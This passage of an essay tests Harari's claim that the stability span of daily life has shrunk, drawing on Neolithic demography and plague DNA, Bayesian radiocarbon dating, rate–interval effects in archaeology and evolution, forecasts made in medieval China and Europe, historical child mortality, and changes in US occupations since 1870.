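*Tracing long-term demographic changes* (2019) estimates population densities and finds no steep fall after the growth in central Europe and southern Scandinavia. Its disagreement with studies that find a collapse may partly reflect the size of the areas compared. If one valley empties while another fills, the total for both may hardly change, even though people in the first valley would have lived through a collapse.

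Researchers also disagree about the causes. Shennan and colleagues found no relationship with climate, whereas *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) links the booms and busts to both solar activity and climate stability. It puts most regional rates of change below 0.5% a year. A population shrinking by 0.5% a year would lose about 14% in thirty years and halve in about 140. Villagers might barely notice such a decline if it were spread evenly, but it might severely disrupt their lives if it came from the abandonment of a few villages. The population curves don't show which of these happened. They are also a poor guide to how many people died, one of many difficulties with ancient population figures.

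### Plague and newcomers

Plague is one possible cause of the decline in northern Europe between about 3300 and 2900 BCE. Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers*, analysed DNA from 108 people buried in Scandinavian tombs. They found the plague bacterium in at least 17% of them and, in one community, three separate waves of infection within about 120 years. Someone there could have grown the same crops as their great-grandparents and still lost much of their family to a disease they had never seen.

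But finding the bacterium in a tomb does not prove that it caused a continental decline. In *Neolithic Yersinia pestis infections in humans and a dog*, Susat, Haller-Caskie and colleagues (2024) found it in only two of 133 people buried at a site in Warburg, Germany, and those two had different strains. The team concluded that plague often entered Neolithic settlements without causing large outbreaks.

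More recent work has found early plague across a much wider area. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* (2025) identifies 42 probable cases, about 3% of the samples tested. The three earliest date from roughly 5,700 to 5,300 years ago and come from western Russia, central Asia and Lake Baikal in Siberia. This spread counts against the view that early plague only occasionally jumped from animals to people and then died out.

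*Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* (2026) reports the plague bacterium in 18 of 46 people, so serious outbreaks did not require crowded farming villages. The cases fall into two phases, four to six centuries apart. People born between them might have lived their whole lives without an outbreak, but those calm centuries would not have helped anyone foresee the second phase.

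In Britain, the Neolithic ended with a change in the population. From about 2450 BCE, people arrived from the continent with distinctive bell-shaped pots called Beakers. Iñigo Olalde and colleagues reported in 2018 that the newcomers' ancestry replaced about 90% of Britain's gene pool within a few centuries. If this took 300 years at a steady rate, the earlier population's share of ancestry fell by roughly a sixth in each generation. Researchers still debate how much disease, violence or differences in family size contributed. The newcomers also grew cereals and kept cattle, so crops and livestock would show far more continuity than genomes.

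### A building boom that lasted about six generations

Better dating can also show that a tradition that seemed long and slow was actually short. Archaeologists have found this with causewayed enclosures, rings of interrupted ditches where early farmers in Britain and Ireland gathered. Earlier researchers had only rough chronologies because they mostly judged radiocarbon dates by eye, as Bayliss, Whittle and Healy explain in *Timing, tempo and temporalities in the early Neolithic of southern Britain*.

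Judging a set of dates by eye tends to make events look longer than they were. Suppose people dug an enclosure and abandoned it within a year, and an archaeologist later dated twenty pieces of antler from it, each with a standard error of 50 years. The dating errors alone would typically put the earliest and latest dates almost 190 years apart. Someone who took that spread at face value would conclude that the site was in use for nearly two centuries.

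A Bayesian model, which combines new evidence with what researchers already know, can correct for much of this. Excavators know, for example, that a sample from the bottom of a ditch is usually older than one from the layers above. The model also assumes that the dates belong to a phase with a beginning and an end, so it can treat some of their scatter as error.

Whittle, Healy and Bayliss's *Gathering Time* (2011) applied such models to nearly 40 enclosures and found that people built most of them between the late 38th and mid-36th centuries BCE, a period of about 150 years, or six generations. People used some sites for up to three centuries and many others much more briefly. Current Archaeology's *Gathering time* reports that the models dated the construction of Hambledon Hill in Dorset to between 3685 and 3640 BCE, and that its first phase of use lasted between 310 and 370 years. Whittle,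 Barclay and colleagues also studied five long barrows, a type of burial mound, and found that people used most of them only briefly.

The book covers 2,350 radiocarbon dates, 427 of them new, according to a review by the archaeologist Alison Sheridan. She admired its scale but disputed its account of how farming reached Britain. She also found its argument about Irish passage tombs circular. A Bayesian model needs an end date for the period it covers, and the book used the appearance of these tombs to mark the end of Ireland's early Neolithic. That choice helped determine how old the tombs seemed. Her main objections do not concern the dates of the English enclosures.

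The same models suggest that farming groups crossed the Channel to south-east England in the 41st century BCE and that farming spread faster from about 3800 BCE. A person in southern England could therefore have grown up among farmers who had never seen an enclosure, then helped to dig one in middle age.

### Why the distant past looks slow

For most of prehistory, archaeologists cannot date finds this precisely. If two finds are a thousand years apart, archaeologists can only calculate the average rate of change over that millennium. These averages are subject to the measurement-interval effect, which means that change usually appears slower when measured over a longer period.

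The geologist Peter Sadler documented this effect for sediments in 1981. Mud and sand settle unevenly on the sea floor. A storm may lay down a thick layer in a day, then nothing may settle for years, or a current may wash some of the layer away. A measurement over a short period can catch the rapid deposition, but one over a million years includes the pauses and losses.

Jerolmack and Sadler (2007), in *Transience and persistence in the depositional record of continental margins*, drew on a database of about 350,000 rates and had 9,632 measurements of accumulated sediment for the continental shelf. Their overall fit implies that the average rate over an interval a hundred times longer is only about a sixth as high. They note that closely spaced dates are easiest to get from young rocks, while measurements over long intervals necessarily include old ones. They consider this link with age too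 weak to explain the main trend in their data. But because of it, someone who ignored the intervals could mistake the effect of interval length for a real acceleration towards the present.

Suppose that every ten years potters toss a coin to decide whether to make their pots' walls 0.1 mm thicker or thinner. The thickness then follows a random walk. After two steps there are four equally likely outcomes: the walls are 0.2 mm thicker in one, 0.2 mm thinner in another, and back to their original thickness in the other two. The average squared change from the original thickness is 0.01 mm² after one step and 0.02 mm² after two, and it grows by another 0.01 mm² with each further step.

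The typical net change is the square root of that average, so it grows with the square root of time. After a hundred steps, which take a thousand years, it is 1 mm, compared with 10 mm if every step had gone in the same direction. The average rate is the net change divided by the time, so it falls as one over the square root of time.

Now suppose that the walls never change, but any two measurements typically differ by 0.1 mm because the archaeologist's readings are slightly off. The typical difference is the same whether the pots were made ten or a thousand years apart. Dividing it by the time between them therefore gives an apparent rate of change that is inversely proportional to that time.

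The table shows the typical average rate of change in wall thickness, in millimetres per century, for these two cases and for walls that thicken by 0.1 mm every decade.

| Years between measurements | Steady thickening | Random walk | Measurement error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

On a graph with logarithmic scales for both rate and interval, each column becomes a straight line. Its slope is 0 for the steady trend, −0.5 for the random walk and −1 for measurement error.

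The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich used these slopes to compare kinds of evolution in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (2001). In a laboratory experiment on 23 generations of mice, the slope was −0.24 for mice selected for large size and −0.15 for those selected for small size, both close to the slope of zero for a steady trend. The slope was −0.84 for mice bred without selection and −1.02 for a large collection of fossil rates.

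Gingerich attributed the fossil slope to evolutionary changes that mostly cancel out, not to measurement error. Traits that move back and forth within fixed limits also give a slope of −1, because their net change stops growing. He calculated that, at typical rates per generation, random changes in body size could have produced the full range of mammals, from shrew to blue whale, in about 65,000 generations, less than 1% of the time they have had since the age of the dinosaurs. On this view, evolution is fast from one generation to the next but looks slow in the fossil record.

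### Perreault's 573 rates

Perreault tested whether human technology follows the same pattern. He collected 573 rates of change from archaeological studies, nearly all of them from North America, for measurements such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pottery, the depth of pit houses and the bore of clay pipes. He compared these with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. To put them all on the same scale, he expressed each rate as the change in the logarithm of a measurement per million years.

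The archaeological rates are lower when measured over longer intervals, with a slope of about −0.6. In Perreault's model, the typical artefact changes by about 2.2% over one year and by about 42% over a thousand years. If it grew by 2.2% every year for a thousand years, it would end up about 2.8 billion times its original size. Most of the yearly changes must therefore cancel out or reflect errors.

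Older rates also tend to cover longer intervals, because more of the record has been lost. Perreault found that the rates fall with age at a slope of about −0.25, so change 10,000 years ago looks about a third as fast as change 100 years ago. He concluded that the measurement-interval effect explains at least part of this pattern. His published models include either the interval or the age, but not both, so we cannot use them to estimate how much real acceleration would remain after correcting for the interval.

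The effect could badly distort the comparison between the Neolithic farmer and a person today. If someone measures Neolithic change over a thousand years and modern change over ten, a slope of −0.6 will make the modern rate look about 16 times as fast, even if the underlying pace has never changed. The distortion would appear even if the observer remembered old and recent events equally well.

A slope of −0.6 is close to a random walk's, but it does not prove that artefacts change at random. A steady trend mixed with measurement error could also give a slope between 0 and −1. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, show that quite different processes can produce the same downward slope. They reanalysed six biological datasets and found that variation in the interval alone explained over 99% of the relationship between rate and interval. They recommend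 plotting the amount of change, rather than the rate, against time, so that time does not enter into both axes.

O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that errors cause most of the pattern in biology. They studied five datasets, covering mutations in DNA, body size, the formation of new species and extinctions. In each dataset, they randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals, so a change in water fleas over one summer might be paired with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. This should have destroyed any real relationship between change and time.

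The shuffled data still gave nearly the same curve. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations of body size, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates, while models fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average. When O'Meara and Beaulieu simulated species forming at a constant rate, with no measurement error, the rates stayed roughly level. Real change exceeded the noise only over long intervals.

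O'Meara and Beaulieu did not study artefacts, and Perreault's slope is flatter than the −1 that noise alone would produce. But archaeologists also measure worn and broken objects and date them imperfectly, so some of their apparent short-term change must be error. O'Meara and Beaulieu consider the usual graph of rates against time uninformative even after correction, and have more confidence in studies that use intervals of equal length. One such study measured bird extinctions in moving 100-year windows and did not find the highest rate in the present. A fair test of accelerating change would similarly compare a Neolithic century with a modern one, for the same kind of object.

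Even after allowing for the length of the interval, Perreault found that technology changes faster than animals' bodies do. Over a month, both change by about 1%. Over a year, artefacts change by 2.2% and bodies by 1.4%. Over a thousand years, artefacts change by 42% and bodies by 6%. When he measured change per generation, counting a human generation as twenty years, technology changed faster over every interval.

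Perreault also thinks that the archaeological record underestimates rapid cultural change. When one style of pot abruptly replaces another, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the same people changed their habits or new people moved in. He included only populations that seemed to have stayed in place, so he may have left out some of the fastest changes. Ancient DNA can now settle some of these cases, as it did for the pottery in western Anatolia. Perreault warns that his results may not apply to social norms, institutions or modern information technology.

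### Which parts of life lasted

Neolithic villagers in many regions could count on people growing cereals, keeping animals and cutting with stone for a thousand years or more. Social customs varied more in how long they lasted. *Female lineages and changing kinship patterns in Neolithic Çatalhöyük* finds that practices favouring the female line lasted for a thousand years, while the custom of burying close relatives together faded. In southern Britain, the main period of enclosure building lasted about 150 years. A growing village might shrink after only a few generations, and plague could overturn a family's life within a single generation.

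The thousand-year span for the Neolithic therefore describes farming, while the span of a few years for today usually describes gadgets or jobs. People still get much of their food from wheat, so by that measure the modern span is also thousands of years long. But most families in rich countries no longer live by farming, so in that respect life has become less stable than it was for a Neolithic villager. To find out whether smaller features of life also change faster now, we would have to compare the same feature in both periods.

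Archaeologists can't tell how long many features of Neolithic daily life lasted, because even good dating leaves gaps of decades. The builders of Hambledon Hill could have adopted and dropped a style of dress, a song or a way of settling quarrels within the 45 years to which archaeologists can date its construction, and almost no trace would survive. So although Neolithic people demonstrably kept some things for centuries, archaeologists cannot show that short-lived customs were rare.

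## The Middle Ages: what could someone in 1018 have foreseen?

Medieval officials and chroniclers dated events to the year and often to the day, so we can check Harari's two examples against the record as if they were forecasts. No real forecast of this kind survives, so in the tests below we imagine a well-informed forecaster who expects life to go on much as before.

### China from 1018 to 1050

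The forecaster gets most of Harari's list right. In 1050 most people in China still farmed, men still held power, and the emperor still needed people to staff his armies and offices. The Song dynasty still ruled. The forecaster could even have named the emperor of 1050, because Zhenzong made his eight-year-old son crown prince in 1018, and the son, Renzong, reigned from 1022 to 1063.

The Khitans of the Liao empire, to the north, did not launch the invasion that Harari's example mentions. The Song had paid them to keep the peace since 1005, and in 1042 agreed to pay more. The Song's war in those years was with the Tanguts in the north-west, whose ruler declared himself emperor in 1038 and fought the Song until 1044. In 1048 the Yellow River burst its banks and took a new course north across the Hebei plain, ruining farmland and driving huge numbers of people from their homes.

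Technology should be a harder test, and historians of Song China often point to paper money, movable type, gunpowder and early-ripening rice. The historian Richard von Glahn describes how merchants in Sichuan, in western China, began issuing paper notes called *jiaozi* at the end of the 10th century in return for deposits of coin, silk and other assets. Many of the firms speculated and failed, so the government took over the notes in 1023. The podcast The Context dates the court's approval of a notes office to 12 January 1024 and the first official notes to 1 April. The two accounts probably differ only in how they convert the calendar, since the Chinese year that began in early 1023 ran into 1024.

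In 1018, someone in Sichuan could already have used private paper notes guaranteed jointly by sixteen money shops, but someone at court in Kaifeng had less reason to expect what came next. In *Currencies in Contest*, Shen (2026) traces the notes to a regional problem with coins. The court had several frontier regions use iron coins to stop copper ones flowing to its enemies. Iron coins were heavy and worth little, so merchants turned to paper for large payments.

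Paper money soon displaced most coin in Sichuan but spread slowly elsewhere. According to von Glahn, the government introduced it in other regions only in the 12th century. A farmer in most of China in 1050 could have lived a whole life without handling a note. Shen estimates that the quantity of notes began to grow exponentially late in the 12th century. Paper was the standard money of the Chinese economy by the time the Mongols conquered the Song in 1276, about 280 years after the first private notes.

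The other three innovations had even less effect on the forecast. The artisan Bi Sheng invented movable type, made of baked clay, in the 1040s, but most Chinese printers kept carving each page into a wooden block until the 19th century. The oldest surviving gunpowder recipes come from a military manual completed in 1044, which we know from later printed editions. But soldiers had used gunpowder in fire arrows before 1018, and guns appeared more than two centuries after the manual.

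In 1012, six years before the forecast begins, Zhenzong sent seed of a hardy rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, to the lower Yangzi region during a drought. It ripened fast enough for farmers in some places to grow two crops a year. The forecaster could have known about the seed but not how far it would spread. Historians still disagree about how quickly farmers adopted it.

Three of the four innovations existed in some form by 1018, and none had changed most people's lives by 1050. This supports Harari's claim that the main features of daily life had a long stability span. It is weaker support for the claim that people could foresee what was coming, because the forecaster would have missed the Tangut war, the flood and the official notes.

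### China to 1127

A forecast extended to 1127 would still be right in its broad parts, but wrong about the political map. The Jurchens, whom the Khitans had ruled or dominated in 1018, destroyed the Liao empire in 1125 and captured Kaifeng in 1127. The Song court fled south, and Shen writes that its territory shrank by half. Someone in 1018 who feared an invasion from the north would have had the right direction, but would have expected a different invader and a date three generations too early.

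Schooling also became less predictable for the families who could afford it. The wealthy parents in Harari's example taught their sons the Confucian classics, which remained useful throughout. But candidates for the main civil-service examination also had to compose poetry, until a reforming government dropped the requirement in 1071. The reformers' opponents restored it after they took power, and the reformers dropped it again in 1094. A boy who started learning verse at eight could have found that it was no longer required by the time he was ready to take the examination.

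### Europe before and after 1300

Harari's European example, from 1016 to 1050, gives a similar result. Europe still had kings, priests and peasants in 1050, but the kings and kingdoms had changed. England had three kings in 1016 alone. Æthelred died in April and his son Edmund in November, and Cnut of Denmark then took the whole country. By 1042 Cnut's sons were dead too, and another of Æthelred's sons was on the throne. In Spain, the caliphate of Córdoba broke up into small kingdoms in 1031.

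The same forecast made in 1300 for 1350 would have had to hold through much worse events. Slavin (2010), in *The Crisis of the Fourteenth Century Reassessed*, names the three most devastating crises in England: the Great Famine (1314 or 1315 to 1322), a cattle plague (about 1315 to 1321), and the Black Death (1348–51).

The famine began with bad weather. Philobiblon's *Notes from Experiencing Famine in Fourteenth-Century Britain* quotes estimates that crop yields fell by 25% in 1315, 25% in 1316 and 14% in 1317. The supply of food fell by more than this, because farmers had to keep some grain for seed. If a farmer normally harvested four sacks and kept one for seed, a 25% loss would leave two sacks to eat instead of three, a third less.

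The same notes attribute the famine itself to population pressure and to institutions, including the customs by which manors disposed of their harvests, because much food was still available. Even someone who had foreseen the rain could not have predicted from it how many people would starve. Perhaps one in ten people in England died between 1315 and 1317. *English Medieval Population* shows that historians' estimates of the population in 1300 range from about 4 million to over 6 million, so the dead may have numbered from 400,000 to more than 600,000.

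The Black Death killed far more. According to Brewminate's *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, scholars once favoured a death rate of about one third for Europe and now consider one half defensible. The population might have recovered within a generation or two if the plague had not kept returning. England's population probably fell by 40–50% between 1348 and 1377.

The survivors had more land each, and those without land could ask for higher pay. By the middle of the 15th century, a day's wages bought an English labourer roughly twice as much as before the plague. But wages fell again as the population recovered, and in about half of the decades between the 1200s and the 1790s, English workers earned more in real terms than they did in 1800. Estimated output per person, however, stayed at a higher level after the 15th century. Serfdom also gradually disappeared in England within about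 150 years of the plague.

By Harari's standard, though, the forecast from 1300 was a success. In 1350 Europe still had kings and priests, most people were still peasants, and they still suffered greatly from famines, plagues and wars. But people could have learned very little about what would happen to them from a forecast that was right even though half the population died.

This prediction also takes no skill to make. A skilful forecast has to beat a simple guess, and for a whole society the obvious guess is that things will stay as they are. Harari's medieval people make that guess. Its success shows that the main features of society were stable, but it can't show that anyone foresaw more than they would have by assuming no change.

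### The same questions for then and now

Harari's comparison also demands more detail for 2050 than for 1050, where getting the broad features right is enough. Harari warns that nobody can predict the specific changes that will happen by 2050, but nobody in 1018 could have predicted the specific changes by 1050 either.

A fairer comparison puts the same questions to both periods, over the same length of time.

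| Question | China, 1018 to 1050 | The world, 2026 to 2058 |
|---|---|---|
| *Coarse:* Will most people farm? | Yes, easy to foresee | No, easy to foresee |
| *Coarse:* Will states collect taxes and keep armies? | Yes, easy to foresee | Almost certainly |
| *Coarse:* Will cereals still be a staple food? | Yes, easy to foresee | Almost certainly |
| *Coarse:* Will governments need people for most office work? | Yes, easy to foresee | Open |
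| *Fine:* Whom will the state fight next? | The Tanguts; the Khitans were the obvious guess | Open for most states |
| *Fine:* What new kind of money will spread, and where? | Government notes in Sichuan; hard to foresee | Open |
| *Fine:* What should an ambitious family teach its children? | The classics, easy to foresee | Open |

Much of the contrast disappears because we can answer several broad questions about 2058 as confidently as anyone in 1018 could have answered them about 1050, although the answers differ. For instance, about a quarter of the world's workers now farm, and hardly anyone expects farmers to become a majority again.

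The comparison still favours Harari on questions about office work and schooling. In 2018 he imagined a child learning to program, only to find by 2050 that AI wrote far better software than people. By 2026, AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Song parents faced nothing comparable, even with the changes to the poetry examination. The apparent loss of foresight therefore comes partly from how detailed the questions are and partly from the changing value of skills. In other areas of life, however, the comparison goes the opposite way.

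### How predictable was a single life?

Harari introduces his argument about the unknown future by predicting that a baby born today "will be thirty-something in 2050". No parent in 1018 could have predicted that a baby would still be alive in 1050. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) collects estimates from societies as different as ancient Rome, medieval England and imperial China, and finds that about half of all children died before adulthood. The worldwide figure is now about 4%. It is about 0.3% in several rich countries and about 15% in Niger, where it is highest.

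The older figures are uncertain, but more likely to be too low than too high, because families often did not register babies who died soon after birth, and infants' bones decay faster than adults'. Our World in Data also checks the figures against population growth. Couples had many more than four children on average, so if most had survived, the population would have more than doubled in each generation. It grew by only about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700.

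When about half of children died before adulthood, guessing that a particular newborn would survive was no more reliable than calling a coin toss. The same guess would be wrong one time in 25 today and about one time in 330 in the safest countries.

Having many children did not make a family's future much easier to foresee. If each of six children had an even chance of surviving, independently of the others, the parents had a one in 64 chance of losing none and about a one in nine chance of losing at least five. In the safest countries today, a couple's two children have a better than 99% chance of both growing up. Our World in Data reports that Sweden now averages 0.006 child deaths per woman.

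Wealth gave children little protection from early death. Five of the emperor Zhenzong's six sons died young, which is why the sixth, Renzong, was the obvious heir in 1018. Renzong lost all three of his sons, and the throne eventually passed to a relative he had adopted. Someone in 1018 could have correctly predicted who would be emperor in 1050, but not who would succeed him.

Harari's figure for life expectancy, about 40, does not show this uncertainty. *Testing the evolutionary basis of the predictive adaptive response hypothesis* analyses church records from four rural Finnish parishes between 1751 and 1877. In these records, 42% of people died before the age of 15, and those who reached 15 lived to about 56 if they were men and 58 if they were women. If half of the children born in Song China died in childhood, at an average age of three, and the rest lived to 57, life expectancy at birth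 would have been 30. Harari's 40 would then be too high for a newborn and too low for a 15-year-old, and it would not reliably predict when either would die.

In Swedish records from the mid-18th century, the ages at death of the middle half of people, ranked by age at death, covered a range of about 65 years. By the 1990s, that range had shrunk to about 15 years. Most of the change came between the 1870s and the 1950s.

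Fewer deaths in childhood account for much of this, but adults' lives also became more predictable. Crombach, Smits and Monden studied 15,144 life tables, which give the chances of dying at each age, and looked only at people who had reached 15. They measured inequality in lifespan with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone dies at the same age. In the best-performing countries, the coefficient has fallen by more than two thirds since 1800.

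The trend has had serious interruptions. Crombach and colleagues report that life expectancy at 15 dropped by 10.8 years for French and Italian men in the 1910s because of the First World War. More recently, *Slowdown in mortality improvements and trends in lifespan inequality across high-income countries* found that ages at death continued to become more similar in most of the rich countries it studied between 2010 and 2019. In the United States they became more varied, partly because more men died early.

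Food was another source of uncertainty. The price of wheat in England more than doubled during the Great Famine. A labourer who had spent half his wages on grain would have needed all of them to buy the same amount at twice the price. In 1699 the economist Charles Davenant published a rule of thumb that a harvest 10% below normal raised the price of grain by 30%, and one 30% below normal raised it by 160%. Households in most rich countries now spend less than a fifth of their budgets on food, and grain makes up only a small part of the price of a loaf, so they can absorb a similar rise in grain prices.

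Bad harvests became less deadly in England before farming or industry had changed much. Parish registers show that the link between harvest failures and deaths had weakened considerably by 1650, though it lasted for another century in London. Real wages were falling at the time, so higher pay cannot be the reason. The change coincided with the introduction of systematic poor relief. If poor relief was the cause, an institution made people's futures more secure without any slowing of technological change.

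### Random shocks in a stable order

A defender of the shrinking horizon could reply that these were random shocks within an order that stayed the same. A Song farmer did not know whether his son would live or his harvest would fail, but he knew roughly how often children died and harvests failed, and both had been as frequent in his grandfather's time. The economist Frank Knight called this "risk", and used "uncertainty" for cases where people do not know the odds. On the defender's view, people used to face mostly risk and now face uncertainty, because the order is changing.

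There is much truth in this. People who know the odds can prepare for them even if they can't predict individual events. Parents had more children than they expected to raise. English villagers farmed strips scattered around the parish, which the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey interprets as insurance against a storm or blight in one part of it. Nobody can prepare in the same way for an occupation to disappear when it has never done so before.

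But the reply does not cover the worst shocks. Western Europe had not had a plague epidemic since the 8th century, so nobody in 1347 could have learned the odds from parents or grandparents. Three failed harvests in a row were also outside ordinary experience. If one harvest in ten failed badly, and each year was independent of the last, the chance that all three harvests in a given three-year period would fail was one in a thousand.

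The existing order did not always survive the shocks. The plague doubled wages and helped end serfdom in England, and the Jurchen invasion put the people of northern China under new rulers. Those rulers began issuing their own paper notes in 1154, three years before they minted any coins.

Accepting this reply also means giving up part of the original claim. If the general order is what matters, the argument is about the stability span of institutions and occupations, and Harari is probably right that this was longer in 1018. If the argument is about what people can foresee in their own lives, the horizon for survival is now far longer. Parents in 1018 had a good idea of what a child should learn, but the child had less than an even chance of living to use it in 1050. Today nearly all children will live to use their education, though it is uncertain how valuable it will be.

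### Expecting continuity and the end of the world

Harari also relies on medieval people's conviction that society would not change. Koselleck, the historian whose terms Rosa borrowed, gives the best-known account of such beliefs in *Futures Past*, a collection of essays from the 1960s and 1970s. He writes that two hundred years ago, peasants still made up as much as 80% of the population in many parts of Europe. They passed their skills from one generation to the next, and their expectations came entirely from their predecessors' experience. New techniques spread so slowly that people could adapt without discarding what they knew.

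Koselleck admits that this picture is simplified. It fits peasants and guild craftsmen better than it fits rulers or, after Copernicus, scholars. The Crusades and later the conquest of distant lands had disturbed the rulers' world.

People could also believe in continuity because they did not notice change. Koselleck's example is Albrecht Altdorfer's painting of Alexander the Great's victory over the Persians in 333 BCE. Altdorfer painted it in 1529 and took care over the numbers of the dead, but he made most of the Persians look like the Turks who besieged Vienna that year. He saw no great difference between a battle of his own time and one more than 1,800 years earlier. His contemporary Machiavelli wrote a chapter arguing that firearms had done little to change war. Anyone who underestimates past change in this way will feel sure that the future will be like the present, but that confidence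 is not evidence that it will be.

Koselleck writes that until well into the 16th century, the same Christians also constantly expected the world to end and kept putting off the end. A peasant could therefore expect both that his son would plough the same field and that the Last Judgement would come, perhaps within his own lifetime. The two beliefs rarely conflicted, because the prophecies concerned the next world and several generations could pass between failed prophecies.

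According to Koselleck, each time the prophecy missed its date, believers took the failure as a sign that the next forecast was more likely to come true. He contrasts this with the political forecasts that Italian and later other European statesmen developed from the 15th century onwards, which weighed several possible outcomes and depended on particular circumstances. If such a forecast failed, nobody could simply reissue it with a new date.

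Over time, scholars predicted a more distant end of the world. In the 15th century, Nicholas of Cusa placed it at the beginning of the 18th, and in the 16th century the French jurist Jean Bodin thought the world might last 50,000 years. By about 1650, prophecies had lost much of their power to prompt political action, partly because governments punished the people who made them.

Martin Luther, however, thought the end was close, partly because events were speeding up. Koselleck quotes a remark from Luther's table talk that God would shorten the last days for the sake of the chosen, and that almost all of the new century had been squeezed into a single decade. Luther meant the years after 1521, when he defended his teachings before the emperor at Worms. Most people around him still worked the land, and the first practical steam engines were nearly two centuries away.

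## Daily life and work since 1870: has the stability span kept shrinking?

For the period since 1870, censuses and economic statistics show, decade by decade, how Americans lived and what work they did, so there is no need to infer the stability span from pottery or chronicles. If change has been accelerating, a shrinking span should be easier to see here than in any earlier period.

### Rosa's three paces of change

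In *Terrorists and high-speed surfers* (2011), Rosa argues that social change has sped up in two jumps. In pre-modern societies it was slower than the turnover of generations, so a son usually took over his father's occupation and the family kept its structure for centuries. In what he calls classical modernity, change reached the pace of a generation. People chose their own occupation and founded their own family, but generally only once. He thinks change has since become faster than that, especially after 1989, so people now go through several jobs and partners in a lifetime.

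Rosa sets the threshold for the earlier jump at 80 to 100 years, the period that the three or four generations alive at one time can remember between them. Once basic conditions change within that period, grandparents expect their grandchildren's lives to differ from their own.

Sociologists have no agreed measure of social change, so Rosa suggests looking at family and work. His evidence for the later jump includes rising rates of divorce and remarriage, and the sociologist Richard Sennett's estimate that an American with a degree changes jobs eleven times in forty years. He also quotes the economist Daniel Cohen, who said that someone starting a career at Ford or Renault could be almost certain of finishing it there, whereas someone starting at Microsoft has no idea where theirs will end.

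To confirm the claim, we would need the same measure for different periods, as Ford's history illustrates. In 1913 Ford's annual labour turnover was about 370%, which means that the average worker stayed for about three months, and lifelong jobs there came later. Americans have also not clearly begun to change employers faster since 1989. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median worker aged 25 or over had been with the same employer for 5.0 years in 1983 and 4.9 years in 2022, although the figure fell for men and rose for women. The American divorce rate climbed for most of the 20th century, but it peaked around 1980 and has fallen since, partly because fewer people marry.

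Job changes are also an imperfect sign of social change. A waiter who works in ten restaurants has had ten jobs in one occupation, and that occupation may have hardly changed. Rosa's claim is about the basic structures of society, so the rate of change in homes and in the mix of occupations is a more useful measure.

### American homes in 1870, 1940 and after 1970

The best-known comparison of homes comes from the economist Robert Gordon, who summarises his book on American living standards since 1870 in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He describes the hundred years after 1870 as a revolution unique in human history, and credits it to a cluster of late 19th-century inventions, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine.

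In 1870 no American home had electric light or a telephone, and most families carried their water in by hand. By 1940, according to Gordon's book, nearly all urban homes had electricity, 94% had piped water, 80% had an indoor flush toilet and 56% had a mechanical refrigerator. Only about a third of farm homes had electricity by then. By 1970 many people had moved from outdoor manual work to air-conditioned workplaces, and life expectancy at birth had risen from 45 to 72.

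Gordon argues that progress since 1970 has been rapid in entertainment, communication and information processing, but slower in food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions. Someone from an American city in 1940 could use most of a modern kitchen and bathroom without much help, whereas someone from 1870 would have needed almost everything in those rooms explained to them in 1940.

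New equipment did not always change how people spent their time. *What Is Social Acceleration?* cites an American survey from 1975 in which people with a washing machine spent four more minutes at home each day than people without one. A vacuum cleaner saved its owner only one minute. People seem to have used much of the time they gained to wash and clean more.

Gordon supports his comparison with figures for output per hour of work. The table's last column converts each growth rate into a doubling time, which equals the stability span if a way of life lasts until output per hour has doubled.

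| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50% | 47 years |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% | 25 years |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62% | 43 years |

Education and additional machinery contributed about as much to growth in each of the three periods, so Gordon attributes the difference to innovation, which he estimates by subtracting those two contributions. The remainder grew almost three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as it did before or afterwards. Growth picked up from 1994 to 2004, when offices replaced paper and filing cabinets with computers, but then slowed again.

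Gordon argues that although these statistics leave out much of what the internet has given people, often for free, they left out even more before 1970. They omitted most of the value of running water, indoor bathrooms and the fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890 to less than 1% in recent decades. He cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who calculated that including the value of longer lives tripled the growth of income per person between 1900 and 1950.

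That answers the objection about living standards, but output per hour is a poor measure of change in friendship, courtship or politics. Phones may have changed all three since 2007 without raising productivity much. Gordon's evidence is strongest for the physical side of daily life, where the stability span seems to have shortened until the middle of the 20th century and then lengthened.

In an earlier paper, *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870* (1999), Gordon suggested that the slow growth of the late 19th century and of the years after 1972 might both be normal. The fast growth in between would then be the exception to explain.

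### How fast the mix of occupations has changed

In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), Deming, Ong and Summers used census data to measure how much American work changed in each period since 1880. They sorted jobs into 20 groups and calculated each group's share of employment at the start and end of a decade. They added up the changes, counting rises and falls alike, and called the total "churn". Between 2012 and 2022, for instance, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment and business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points to the total.

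They found the most churn between 1940 and 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points in those thirty years. Transport's share fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways, while office and professional work grew rapidly. Churn was also higher from 1880 to 1900 than in any decade of the computer era, but that figure covers twenty years because the 1890 data are missing. The calmest period was 1990 to 2017.

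*False Alarmism* (2017), published by ITIF, a think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, reached a similar conclusion for 1850 to 2015 and described occupational churn as being at a historic low. It adds only a little evidence, because both studies rely on the same censuses.

These results support the earlier of Rosa's two jumps. More than 40% of American workers farmed in 1880 and about 3% did in 1970, so the country's main occupation nearly disappeared within 90 years, about as long as grandparents and grandchildren can remember between them. But Rosa says that change became faster than a generation mainly after 1989, when the mix of occupations was entering its most stable period on record.

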